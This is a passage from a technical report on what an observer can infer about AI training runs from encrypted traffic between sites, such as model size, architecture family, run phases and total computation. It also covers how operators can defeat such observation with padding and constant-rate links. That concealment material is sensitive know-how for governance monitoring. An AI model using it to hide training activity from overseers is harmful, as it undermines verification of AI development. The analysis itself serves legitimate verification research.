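In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator could place some experts at another site. Each layer with experts would then send tokens over the link and receive the results. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* calculates that moving a token to an expert on another group of chips transfers w values each time. These transfers would happen in both the forward and the backward pass.

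Suppose one site processes 8,192 tokens at a width of 7,168 and sends each token to eight experts, and half of all the experts are at another site. On average, four of each token's experts are at the other site. At two bytes per value, the first site sends 8,192 × 4 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or about 470 megabytes, for one layer. If it sends only one copy of each token for the other site to distribute, the traffic falls to at most 117 megabytes. The observer could count the layers with experts but would again know only a product of the other quantities.

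A mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to experts according to the text, so the number of tokens crossing the link would vary between batches. Other forms of parallelism, such as pipeline parallelism with fixed settings, do not produce this variation. Irregular exchanges in every layer would therefore be good evidence of a mixture-of-experts model.

Operators are unlikely to provide that evidence. Chen and colleagues consider expert routing hard to run between data centers because every layer needs large, changing exchanges. Most operators would presumably keep a full set of experts at each site, so the absence of routing traffic between sites is only weak evidence that a model has no experts. If an operator did combine distant experts with pipeline stages, some transfers might be hard to classify as one or the other. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* points out that a token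 may move to a new expert and a new pipeline stage in the same transfer.

The table shows what each pattern could reveal to an observer who had separated it from other traffic.

| Traffic pattern | What an observer could calculate | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One summed exchange | Total bytes | Layers, width and experts |
| Gradients by layer, with gaps | Number of layers, and width if the design and precision are known | Function of each parameter |
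| Pipeline transfers | Tokens × width × bytes per value | Individual factors and number of layers |
| Separate embedding fragment | Vocabulary × width × bytes per value | Number of layers |
| Expert routing between sites | Number of layers with experts, and a product that includes width | Total number of experts |

### Classifiers trained on labeled traffic

With a classifier, researchers don't need to work out what each transfer contains. They record the traffic of known models, calculate features such as the average packet size, and train a program to find combinations of features that separate one type of model from another. They then test it on recordings it was not trained on. Jiang and colleagues separated data-parallel from pipeline-parallel traffic inside a data center using a fixed rule about flow sizes. The experiments on recognizing model architectures used learned classifiers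 and were done in federated learning.

In each round of these experiments, a server sent the model to several devices and averaged the updates they returned. The model families included convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across their input and are common in image recognition, and recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one element at a time and carry information forward from earlier elements. The newest of the three studies also included Transformers.

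The type of test matters as much as the score. In a closed-world test, all the traffic comes from families in the training data, so the classifier only has to choose among them. An open-world test also includes traffic from outside those families, which the classifier should reject. An observer of a real network needs a classifier that can do this, because most traffic there does not come from a model in the training set.

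All three studies report the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high. A classifier that labels everything as a CNN would find every CNN but have poor precision, while one that applies the label only once, correctly, would have perfect precision but miss most CNNs.

### A first test on one computer

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) describes a feasibility test on a single computer. The server and its clients were separate programs that exchanged data through the machine's internal network. The CNNs learned to recognize images from two datasets, and the RNNs learned to forecast sunspot numbers. The researchers varied the models and training settings and made some recordings while a web browser was also producing traffic.

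For each recording, they calculated statistics on packet sizes, directions and the gaps between packets. They left out each recording's length because it depended only on when they stopped capturing traffic. CNN packets were larger and more uniform, while RNN packets came at more regular intervals.

The training set contained eight recordings from each family, and the test set contained 12 CNN and 11 RNN recordings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified all 23 correctly. A support vector machine and gradient-boosted trees each misclassified one, for an accuracy of 95.65%.

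A perfect score on 23 recordings leaves considerable uncertainty about a classifier's true accuracy. Even one that is right 88% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 23 right. The recordings also resembled the training data, since they came from the same machine and the same few tasks. Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge that the small dataset probably led the classifiers to learn details specific to these recordings. They also warn that packet loss, congestion and several models training at once could make the method less effective.

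### FLARE on encrypted Wi-Fi

FLARE, by Shuvo and colleagues, is a more realistic test. A small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook trained models over Wi-Fi while the observer recorded encrypted traffic at the access point. The models included standard CNNs such as ResNet18 and several kinds of RNN. The observer could tell the devices apart by their fixed hardware addresses, and each device trained only one model at a time.

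The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 250 to 300 seconds, since an observer might start recording at any point during training. They calculated two sets of features for each window. Flow-level features summarized the whole window with statistics on packets per second and on packet sizes in each direction. Packet-level features included a histogram of packet lengths and the size and timing of the window's first and last packets.

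One random forest used the flow-level features and another used the packet-level features. Each gave a probability that the window belonged to a given family, and a third classifier combined the two probabilities. The researchers ran this process separately for CNNs and RNNs, so a window could be assigned to neither family. This makes the design better suited to open-world testing than a forced choice between the two.

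In the closed-world test, the combined classifier reached F1 scores of 0.992 for CNNs and 0.980 for RNNs. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) cites these scores as evidence that architectures can leak stable communication signatures despite differences in devices and data. The open-world results support a weaker conclusion, because the same classifier's scores fell to 0.914 for CNNs and 0.880 for RNNs when the test included architectures absent from training. About 15% of the windows it labeled as CNNs came from something else, and it missed 20% of the RNN windows.

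The open-world scores were also much less stable. If the published standard deviations describe the five runs mentioned in the paper, the 95% confidence intervals would extend down to about 0.83 for CNNs and 0.76 for RNNs. The advantage of combining features disappeared in some cases. With gradient-boosted trees as the final classifier, flow-level features alone scored 0.929 and 0.917, compared with 0.909 and 0.879 for the combination. Packet-level features alone scored 0.510 and 0.554. But the flow-level results varied more between runs, so these scores don't show that it is better to leave out the packet-level features.

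Scores generally rose as the observation window grew from 60 to 240 seconds, stayed fairly level up to 420 seconds and then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to very long windows averaging out distinctive patterns and including idle periods. An observer could avoid this by dividing a long recording into shorter windows and combining the results.

In a later version of the paper, Shuvo and colleagues explain why the features might work. They link packet sizes to the number of parameters and the gaps between packets to the amount of computation. They acknowledge that members of the same family, such as ResNet and DenseNet, are still hard to tell apart.

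### FLINT on 5G scheduling records

Shuvo and colleagues tested a coarser kind of observation with FLINT. A 5G base station encrypts users' data but broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that specify when and how much each device may send or receive. The observer sees the size, time and direction of these allocations, but not the packets. These observations are more like a byte count on an encrypted tunnel than FLARE's packet records are, but they still separate the traffic of different devices, which a tunnel does not.

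The base station gave devices temporary identifiers that could change, so FLINT first had to group the identifiers by device. In a roughly ten-minute capture of 39,669 records, it correctly assigned eight identifiers to three devices.

FLINT examined traffic in 300-second windows and analyzed each in three ways. A wavelet analysis measured how much the traffic varied over short and long time scales. Another set of features described the training rounds, including their spacing and the amount of data sent in each direction. A small neural network tracked changes from one round to the next. A classifier then combined the three results. FLINT also used the surrounding traffic to fill gaps where the receiver had probably missed records.

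In the closed-world test, FLINT achieved a macro F1 score of 0.930, averaged across the three families. Its F1 score was 0.978 for RNNs, 0.918 for Transformers and 0.895 for CNNs. In most errors, FLINT confused CNNs and Transformers. The researchers explain that the amount of traffic doesn't clearly distinguish models of different families when their parameter counts are similar, so the classifier has to rely on timing.

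Part of FLINT's advantage over FLARE came from filling the gaps. A version of FLARE adapted to the scheduling records scored 0.834 without gap filling and 0.877 with it. FLINT without gap filling scored 0.862, which is 0.028 above the adapted FLARE and well within the variation between test rounds. The rhythm features with gap filling scored 0.909 on their own. This supports the paper's claim that timing is informative, though these features also included the size of each update.

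The scores could be too high if windows from the same training session were in both the training and test data. FLINT treats each window as an independent observation, but neighboring windows share a device, model and settings. A classifier might then recognize the session instead of the family. Testing only on sessions that were not in the training data would rule this out.

### Unfamiliar traffic

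FLINT's open-world test showed a more serious weakness. The classifier rejected a window if its highest probability was below a threshold chosen to keep about 90% of windows from known families. It rejected only 11.1% of the unfamiliar windows, which included new model variants and background traffic.

The threshold was supposed to reject about 10% of known windows, so a rejection rate of 11.1% for unknown ones is barely higher. The classifier's confidence gave almost no indication of whether the traffic came from a family in its training data. FLINT still scored 0.909 on the known windows it accepted, so a good closed-world result can hide this problem.

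The consequences depend on how common unfamiliar traffic is. If an observer recorded 1,000 windows, 100 of them from known families, FLINT would accept about 90 of those and about 800 of the other 900. Roughly nine out of ten accepted windows would come from families it had never learned, even if it labeled every familiar window correctly.

FLARE's better open-world results do not show that it has solved this problem, because it used a different method from FLINT and was tested on different unfamiliar traffic. It trained a separate classifier for each family against everything else, while FLINT applied a confidence threshold to a three-way choice. FLINT concludes that confidence thresholds are not enough and that the task needs methods designed to recognize unfamiliar classes.

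| Study | Data | Closed-world result | Open-world result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain | Packets on one computer, with 16 training and 23 test recordings | 100% accuracy with random forest | Not reported |
| FLARE | Encrypted Wi-Fi packets from three devices | F1 of 0.992 for CNNs and 0.980 for RNNs | F1 of 0.914 for CNNs and 0.880 for RNNs |
| FLINT | 5G scheduling records from three devices | Macro F1 of 0.930 for three families | 88.9% of unfamiliar windows wrongly accepted |

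### What the classifiers may have recognized

In FLARE, the CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences such as heart recordings and sensor data, so the family labels overlapped with the tasks. Shuvo and Hossain's experiment had the same division. The datasets differ in size and in the work needed to process them, which could affect the length of a training round regardless of the architecture. A classifier could therefore get a high score partly by recognizing the task.

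FLARE used several datasets within each family, so its classifier did not depend on a single image collection or time series. But without CNNs trained on sequences or RNNs trained on images, the experiment could not separate the effects of family and task. A stronger test would train both families on the same data, with similar parameter counts and round times. Any drop in accuracy would show how much the classifiers had relied on differences other than architecture.

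This distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know what a device is doing. The researchers point out that the model family can reveal the kind of data on the device, and they argue that knowing the family would help an attacker interfere with training more effectively. The distinction does matter to an operator of training sites, because it determines whether the results apply to a different set of models.

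### From small devices to large training sites

In both the federated-learning experiments and a two-site run, machines alternate between computing and exchanging updates, and FLINT shows that a classifier can work with coarse measurements of this pattern. A tunnel that hides individual packet sizes would not by itself make classification impossible.

ResNet18 has roughly 11 million parameters, so a 32-bit update is about 45 megabytes, compared with 20 gigabytes in the earlier 10-billion-parameter example. Most packets in a transfer that large are full, so a histogram of their lengths would contain little information. All-reduce traffic is also balanced, so it lacks some of the directional differences available in federated learning.

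The observation windows would have to change as well. In FLINT's experiments, undisturbed rounds took an average of 44 seconds for one CNN and 26 seconds for one RNN, so a 300-second window contained about seven CNN rounds or 11 RNN rounds. A local-update run that synchronizes every 100 three-second steps would do so only once in that time, and the observer would need a 35-minute window to see seven synchronizations. Plain data-parallel training with 10-second steps would produce 30 exchanges in 300 seconds.

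Timing is also a weaker clue to architecture at a large site than on a laptop, where the hardware is fixed and a model that needs more computation takes longer. At a large site, the operator can shorten each training step by adding chips or lengthen it by using a larger batch, so two runs with very different architectures can have the same step time.

In data-parallel training, the type of layer does not affect the traffic on its own. If a Transformer and a recurrent model have the same parameter count, precision, exchange schedule and step time, an observer sees the same bursts at the same intervals. A classifier could tell them apart only by other differences, such as the order in which groups of gradients become ready, and it could not detect that order if the system sent all the gradients in one exchange.

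The broad labels are also of limited use, because an observer who knows that a site is training a large language model can already guess that it is probably a Transformer. Knowing whether the model is dense or mixture-of-experts, or how many layers it has, would be more informative, but none of the three studies tested this. The parallel layout is a more promising target for a classifier because it changes the direction, number and size of transfers, although a tunnel would still hide much of the evidence used inside data centers.

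Training such a classifier would require labeled recordings of similar multi-site runs. Outsiders have few of these and can't easily produce their own, since a large run needs thousands of chips. They could simulate the traffic, but the classifier might then learn the simulator's assumptions. For a single unfamiliar run, the formulas for transfer size are a safer starting point because their assumptions are explicit.

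An operator has better data because it knows what its own links carried. It could record the same link while training dense and mixture-of-experts models at several widths, keeping the training data, number of chips and step time the same where possible. It should test the classifier on whole runs left out of the classifier's training, and include backups, inference and unfamiliar models in the test traffic. The rate at which the classifier mistakes this other traffic for a known architecture would show whether someone watching the link could trust its labels. A closed-world test cannot measure that rate because it includes only known architectures.

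## Following a run from start to finish

A large training run lasts weeks or months, and its settings usually change during that time. An observer who records the link throughout can note the time between synchronizations and the number of bytes in each, along with any other traffic. Change-point detection then divides the record into phases. Explaining the changes is harder, because several events can affect the traffic in the same way.

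The traffic changes described below are inferences from schedules and failure logs that developers have published, not observations of a link.

### Test runs and the first full-scale steps

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides this long phase into five typical stages. Developers first make small runs to test changes to the algorithm, then train at full scale on general text. Next they shift the data toward skills such as math and coding, and then train on longer texts. Some add an annealing stage, in which they adjust the mix of data to stabilize the final performance.

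The small runs use fewer copies of the model. If all the copies fit at one site, the link carries no synchronization traffic, so the observer will date the start of the project too late. If the small runs use the link, bursts should appear for hours or days, stop, and return at a different interval or size. Another team's small model or engineers testing the network with repeated all-reduces would produce the same pattern.

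A slow first step is a clearer sign that a full-scale run has started. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the first step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software still has to compile code and load data. An observer would see a long wait after the first activity on the link and then a steady rhythm. A restart also has a slow first step, but its bursts should be the same size as those before the gap in traffic.

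The interval between synchronizations may keep changing after the run starts. Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 chips that went through 28 separate runs in 10 days because of failures and changes to the training code or strategy. In two production jobs on 9,600 chips, such changes eventually made training 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. With the same batch size and number of chips, the interval would shrink in steps to about 80% and 63% of its original length, with a short gap in traffic before each step. Adding chips or reducing the batch size would also shorten the interval.

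### Interruptions and restarts

In fully synchronous training, one failed chip can halt the whole job. The bursts then stop in both directions until the operator replaces the faulty machine and reloads the last checkpoint. If the checkpoint is stored at another site, a large one-way transfer comes before the slow first step.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours on average, during 54 days of pre-training a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of those had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time. The chips were all in one building, so no gradients crossed a link between sites. If the same job had been split between two sites, an observer would probably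 have seen several gaps a day in the traffic between them.

The length of a gap is weak evidence of its cause. Wan and colleagues measured an average of 93 seconds to restart after a common type of chip error and 57 seconds after a deliberate change to code or data. The restart method affects the length more. On 16,384 chips, updating the code in place took 65 seconds, while sending the whole job back to the scheduler took 768. A job that hangs without an error message can leave a gap of 30 or 60 minutes before the software times out. On shared clusters, a gap can also mean that the job is waiting in a queue. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes having to queue each new job until enough machines were free.

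Some newer systems keep training when part of the job fails. Salpekar and colleagues ran 12 copies of a model on about 98,000 chips in four nearby buildings and deliberately stopped one. All training stalled for about three minutes before the other 11 copies continued. When the missing copy returned, one step took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

An observer of a similar run between distant sites would see the traffic pause twice, with an almost normal rhythm in between. Each copy processes its own share of the data, so losing one doesn't slow the others, but it does reduce the data processed per step by a twelfth. An observer who assumed an unchanged batch size would overestimate progress by 9% while the copy was missing. By the ring formula, each remaining copy would send only 0.8% less. A returning copy fetches the current model and optimizer state from a healthy one, which would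 produce a large one-way transfer if the two were at different sites.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run across several data centers that also continued after local failures. The run lost tens of seconds per interruption, then ran at about 97% of its usual throughput until the failed chips recovered. If the remaining chips took over all the work, a 10-second step would take about 0.3 seconds longer. Averaging 25 steps would reduce the error from the half-second variation assumed in the earlier timing example to 0.1 seconds, so the observer could detect the slowdown within minutes.

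Heat can also slow a run. The throughput of the Llama 3 run varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. A small slowdown that returns every afternoon is probably due to temperature, while one that follows a gap is more likely due to missing chips.

Saving checkpoints adds regular traffic if they go to another site. *JT-Safe* (2025) reports saving one every five minutes, while the system of Salpekar and colleagues saves one every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. In local-update training, the synchronization interval alone doesn't show the step time, but an observer who knew that the operator saved a checkpoint every 100 steps could calculate it by dividing the time between checkpoints by 100. This wouldn't work if the operator saved them at fixed time intervals.

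### Larger batches and longer sequences

Many developers increase the batch size during training, because small batches make the early steps more stable and large ones use the chips more efficiently. This lengthens the interval between synchronizations but doesn't change the volume of traffic in each one.

The Llama 3 run started with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them after 252 million tokens and doubled them again after 2.87 trillion. With 16,384 chips at their reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP per second each, a step would take about 1.6, 3.1 and 6.2 seconds at the three batch sizes. The first change would come within two minutes of training, too early to stand out from the irregular start. The second would come about two weeks into the run and suddenly double the time per step.

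Losing half the chips would also double the interval. If a step consists of 9.6 seconds of computation followed by a 0.4-second burst, either event would extend the quiet stretch to 19.2 seconds and leave the burst unchanged. In local-update training, doubling the number of steps between synchronizations would have the same effect. A congested link is easier to recognize because it lengthens the burst.

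A lasting increase in the interval suggests a larger batch, especially if no failure came before it. Operators can replace lost chips within minutes or hours, after which the old interval returns. But if an operator adds chips and increases the batch size together, the interval may barely change. At the speeds reported for Llama 3, a batch of 8 million tokens on 8,192 chips would take 5.8 seconds, almost as long as 16 million tokens on 16,384 chips.

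Longer sequences can also lengthen the interval, because attention takes more work per token as the sequence grows. Late in pre-training, the Llama 3 developers raised the sequence length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion tokens, and kept the batch at 16 million tokens. The extra attention work could have lengthened a step from about 6 seconds to 11. The 11-second figure is an upper estimate because it treats every sequence as a single document. The model ignored tokens from other documents in the same sequence, which can reduce the work if the software skips those calculations.

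Developers of more recent models have used similar schedules. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the batch grew from 14 million to 56 million tokens early in training, and the sequence length later rose from 8,000 to 32,000 and then 128,000 while the batch size stayed the same. The *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes an increase from 16 million to 80 million tokens per batch, with longer sequences near the end. The model in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) trained on 7 trillion tokens in short sequences in its first stage and on longer sequences only in its last.

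The batch size doesn't always change, however. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a run whose five stages all used batches of 33.5 million tokens. The first three differed in their data, and an observer would probably have seen no boundary between them. The table assumes that the number of chips stayed the same.

| Run | Documented change | Expected effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Batch doubled twice; sequences 16 times as long by the end | Doubles twice, then lengthens in several smaller jumps |
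| *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* | Batch 5 times as large; sequences 4 times as long near the end | Grows about fivefold, then slightly more |
| *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* | Batch 4 times as large early on; sequences 16 times as long later | Grows about fourfold, then lengthens twice more |
| *A.X K1 Technical Report* | Sequences from 4,096 to about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens over the last 600 billion tokens | May lengthen twice, late in the run |
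| *No Second Run* | Same batch throughout; longer sequences in the last two stages | Stays the same in the first three stages, then may lengthen |

Wan and colleagues note, however, that developers often add machines as they extend the sequence length, which could cancel the increase in the interval. Developers may also have to divide the work among the chips differently. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a separate layout for sequences of about a million tokens, with only 48 sequences in each batch. Switching to a new layout usually requires a restart, so a short gap in the traffic followed by a lasting change in the interval is a plausible sign of a new stage.

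### When the bursts stop

When pre-training ends, the synchronization traffic stops permanently. For the first few hours, this looks like a failure. If all previous gaps were shorter than an hour, a full day without traffic makes the end of the run or a deliberate pause much more likely. A one-way transfer about the size of the model would be evidence that the run has ended, since the operator may be copying the finished model to the sites that will serve it.

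The operator could also have canceled the run, moved it to a single site or sent the traffic over another link. The run's length does little to show whether it finished. Effective training time was reported as 36 and 49 days for the two smaller Salamandra models and estimated at 215 days for the largest, so an observer can't assume that a run is complete when its traffic stops after seven weeks.

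### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. Some chips generate attempts at tasks, a scoring system rates them, and other chips adjust the model's weights to make good attempts more likely. If the attempts are generated at other sites, the training site sends those sites updated weights and receives the generated text.

If the site sends all the weights, the size of each transfer reveals the model's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run across distant sites that sent a 32-billion-parameter model to its generating machines at two bytes per parameter. Each round moved 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 gigabits per second. An observer who assumed two bytes per parameter would estimate 31 billion parameters.

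Several newer systems send only what has changed, so traffic volume no longer indicates model size. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights so slightly that most of those stored at low precision don't change from one step to the next. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SparseRL-Sync* that if 99% of weights stay the same, sending only the positions and values of the rest reduces traffic about a hundredfold. The generating site can still reconstruct the new weights exactly.

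*AuroraRL* (2026) compares the two approaches on an emulated link. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a full model with 8 billion parameters took 17.3 seconds, while sending the differences took 0.25 seconds. The link can carry at most 0.31 gigabytes in 0.25 seconds. An observer who mistook this for a complete set of 16-bit weights would estimate at most 156 million parameters, about one-fiftieth of the actual number.

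The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production run with GPUs in three regions. After every step, the training chips compare the new weights with the last version they uploaded and send the compressed differences to cloud storage. The model's 1.04 trillion parameters would take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, but the differences total only a few gigabytes. An observer who mistook a 5-gigabyte update for the full weights would underestimate the model's size by a factor of about 400.

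A new generating site needs a full copy of the model before it can apply any differences. An observer who recorded that first transfer could still estimate the model's size.

Sending updates through storage also hides who receives the weights. In the Composer 2 run, generating clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the updates without a direct connection to the training cluster. An observer at the training site would see the uploads to a storage service but not the downloads. In the tests in *AReaL-DTE* (2026), all the compared systems also sent updates between clusters through storage.

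The returning traffic can be larger than the generated text alone. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the machines that generate its text also send back a record of which experts were used for each token in every layer that has them. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token in each layer, that record has 480 entries per token. At two bytes per entry, it takes up 960 bytes, compared with about four for the token itself.

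The traffic pattern depends on how the operator coordinates training and generation. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a setup that broadcasts the new weights after every step while the generating machines pause briefly. Between sites, this might appear as an outgoing burst and a short dip in the returning traffic. If generation continues during the update, the dip may disappear.

Small one-way transfers could also be backups. Even within the same run, some transfers of weights aren't for training. For example, the Composer 2 developers also sent some versions of the model to other regions for evaluation.

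The table brings together the expected changes from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

| Event | Interval | Volume per synchronization | Other traffic | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test runs | Differs between tests | Same as the full run or smaller | Usually none | Another team's model, network tests |
| Full-scale start | Slow first step, then regular | Full update | Possibly copies of data | Restart |
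| Whole job stops | Gap of a minute to hours | None during the gap | Checkpoint transfer before restarting | Maintenance, code change, queue, rerouted traffic |
| One copy drops out | Two pauses, otherwise unchanged | Nearly unchanged | State transfer to the returning copy | Two unrelated short stops |
| Chips lost and work shared among the rest | Longer | Unchanged | Usually none | Larger batch, longer sequences, more local steps |
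| Larger batch | Longer | Unchanged | Usually none | Lost chips, longer sequences, more local steps |
| Longer sequences | Longer | Unchanged | Usually none | Larger batch, lost chips |
| Faster code or more chips | Shorter | Unchanged | Usually none | Smaller batch |
| End of pre-training | No further bursts | None | One-way copy of the model | Cancellation, long failure, move to another link |
| Reinforcement learning | Every step or round | All weights or only differences, one way | Generated text in return | Backups, copies for evaluation or serving |

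### What the traffic doesn't show

An observer can follow the pace of pre-training but can't tell whether the model is learning, because a change in the loss (the error in the model's predictions) affects only the values in the gradient, which encryption hides.

The learning rate, which sets how large a correction the optimizer makes at each step, and the data mixture stay hidden for the same reason. The loss of the German and English model dropped sharply when its developers switched datasets and began to lower the learning rate, but neither change alters the amount of gradient data sent. The Motif 2 developers adjusted their data mixture at every step, and the A.X K1 developers note that their learning-rate phases don't match their data stages. An observer who discovered one of these schedules couldn't derive the other from it.

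Sparse updates in reinforcement learning may be a partial exception. The way they are compressed makes their size depend on how many weights changed, so the size could rise or fall with the learning rate. An observer would still have to separate this effect from those of different tasks and stages of training.

Restarts are poor evidence of trouble with the model. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in three months across all the language-model training jobs on their platform. Deliberate changes to code or data accounted for 17.3% of them, and invalid numerical results, which can be a sign that training has gone wrong, accounted for 0.3%. After a deliberate restart, engineers sometimes repeated several steps to check that the new code gave identical results, and an observer would count those repeated steps as progress.

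The traffic also does not show whether the run succeeded. Developers usually train on long sequences late in a run, so a change in traffic consistent with this stage would suggest that they considered the model worth finishing. They could still be disappointed with the result and never release it.

### Estimating the total computation

The total computation of a run is its length multiplied by its uptime, meaning the share of that time in which the chips were training, and by the useful computing rate. Suppose an observer sees synchronization for 60 days with 90% uptime, and the sites perform 4×10^19 useful FLOP per second. The total is

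60 × 86,400 × 0.9 × 4×10^19 ≈ 1.9×10^26 FLOP

The traffic shows the run's length and uptime, but the computing rate has to come from another source. The assumed rate is realistic for a very large site. In the test by Salpekar and colleagues, 98,000 chips each performed about 450 trillion FLOP per second, for a total of 4.4×10^19 FLOP per second.

Measuring uptime improves the estimate only modestly, because published values are fairly similar. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Wan and colleagues report up to 97%. *Gemini* says that the share of useful time in Google's largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. Salpekar and colleagues calculate 80% for their new system at 100,000 chips and 44% for the older method of stopping everything after each failure. For a well-run job, an observer who guessed 90% would usually be within about 12% of the true value.

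The length of the run matters more, and outsiders can easily get it wrong. Wan and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, give 54 days as the length of the Llama 3 run, but the original Llama 3 paper calls this a "snapshot period". At 90% uptime and 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, 16,384 chips would perform 2.8×10^25 FLOP in 54 days. The Llama 3 paper gives a total of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which would take about 75 days at that rate. A traffic record covering the whole run would have prevented this mistake.

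Repeated work is another source of error, because steps that the operator discards and runs again produce normal bursts. If a run has 10-second steps, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a failure every 2.8 hours, the average failure wipes out 50 steps, or 500 seconds of work, which is about 5% of the time between failures. More frequent checkpoints reduce the loss.

The uncertain computing rate usually causes the largest error. If the estimated rate is wrong by a factor of two, so is the total. The observer can track only relative changes in the rate. For example, if the batch is unchanged, a 20% shorter interval means a 25% higher rate.

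To convert the total into tokens, the observer also needs the parameter count. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 1.9×10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 78 trillion tokens for a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 19 trillion for one with 1.6 trillion, two of the candidates that the observer couldn't tell apart by traffic volume. If the larger model were a mixture of experts with 49 billion active parameters, the same computation would cover about 635 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its model of that size on 33 trillion, so the observer would have reason to doubt either this architecture or the estimated computing rate.

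### Power use and public statements

Electricity use can help with the part of the calculation that traffic leaves open. The chips in the Llama 3 run were rated at 700 watts each. At the speed Salpekar and colleagues report, 4×10^19 FLOP per second would take about 89,000 of these chips, with a combined rating of 62 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. An observer who knew a site's power draw and type of chip could reverse this calculation to estimate its computing rate. The estimate would still depend on how efficiently the operator used the chips and how much power went to other work.

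Power use can also show when a large job starts or stops. The Llama 3 developers report sudden swings of tens of megawatts when all their chips waited or restarted together. Operators have reasons besides concealment to smooth out these swings. Salpekar and colleagues' system prevents abrupt changes in power use. This could hide a short stop from someone watching the electricity supply, but the synchronization traffic would still pause.

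Comparing the two records could resolve some of the ambiguities. If the interval doubles while power use stays about the same, a larger batch is more likely than the loss of half the chips. If power use also falls by nearly half, lost chips are the better explanation. The traffic can also suggest that two sites are training the same model, which is hard to tell from their separate electricity use.

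Public statements are often more informative than either record. The Llama 3 paper gives the exact parameter count, the number of chips, the batch sizes and the total computation, and the Composer 2 report gives the total and active parameters. However, developers usually publish such details only after training, and some never do. An observer of the traffic could learn about a run during training, so operators are most exposed when they haven't announced a run.

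## Padding, constant-rate links and their costs

An operator can change what an observer sees by adding meaningless bytes, delaying transfers or sending data continuously. These measures hide different things, and those with the least overhead leave in place the clues most useful to the observer.

| Defense | What it hides | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized packets | Lengths of individual packets | Bytes per exchange, timing |
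| Exchanges padded to a few set sizes | Exact bytes per exchange | Size class, timing |
| Random delays | Exact time of a single exchange | Average interval, bytes per exchange |
| Constant rate during training only | Bytes per exchange, interval, pauses | Start and end of the run, chosen rate |
| Constant rate at all times | Bytes per exchange, interval, pauses, start and end of the run | Chosen rate |

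The calculations below reuse the example of two sites that each send 800 gigabytes every 10 seconds. They assume a link that carries 10 terabits per second in each direction.

### Padding packets and exchanges

Packet padding hides little in training traffic, though it hides a lot on a web connection, where packet lengths vary with the page. An exchange of 800 gigabytes fills about 533 million packets of 1,500 bytes, and padding can lengthen only the short ones, such as acknowledgments and the ends of messages. This hides a rough hint about the number of messages, but an observer can still count about 800 gigabytes per burst.

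To hide that total, the operator has to pad the whole exchange. Suppose it allows only M sizes and adds dummy bytes to bring each exchange up to the next allowed size. The observer then learns at most log₂ M bits of information about the size from each exchange, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With eight allowed sizes, doubling from 32 to 4,096 gigabytes, the limit is three bits. If every exchange in a run has the same true size, they all have the same padded size, so the observer learns no more about the true size from a thousand exchanges than from one.

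In the example, the operator would pad 800 gigabytes to 1,024, adding 28% to the traffic. The observer would know only that the true size was above 512 gigabytes and no more than 1,024. The four candidate parameter counts, one for each common precision, would become four adjoining ranges that together cover any model between 128 billion and 2.05 trillion parameters.

If each allowed size is double the last, padding adds 44% to the traffic on average, assuming true sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Spacing the sizes 10% apart would add only about 5%, but the observer could still place the true size within 10%. Such fine spacing is hardly worth using when the unknown numerical precision already leaves an eightfold uncertainty.

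Random padding works much worse than fixed sizes. If the operator added a random amount between 0 and 400 gigabytes to each exchange, it would send 25% more data on average. But an observer could estimate the true size from the smallest of a day's 8,640 exchanges, which would on average exceed it by only about 0.05 gigabytes.

### A test of padded updates

Shuvo and colleagues tested size padding against FLINT, their classifier for 5G scheduling records. They compressed each federated-learning update where possible and then padded it to 5 or 10 megabytes. This increased traffic by 14% to 89%. FLINT still identified the model family in 79.8% of the padded samples, but the results varied widely.

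| Model family and padded size | Correct | Wrong family | Rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 5 MB | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| CNN, 10 MB | 85.2% | 0% | 14.8% |
| RNN, 5 MB | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RNN, 10 MB | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All samples | 79.8% | 7.1% | 13.1% |

The paper's explanation is that padding hid the size of the updates but left the timing of the training rounds visible. This fits the RNN results, since FLINT had found RNNs the easiest family to recognize before padding, and changing the size of their updates made no difference.

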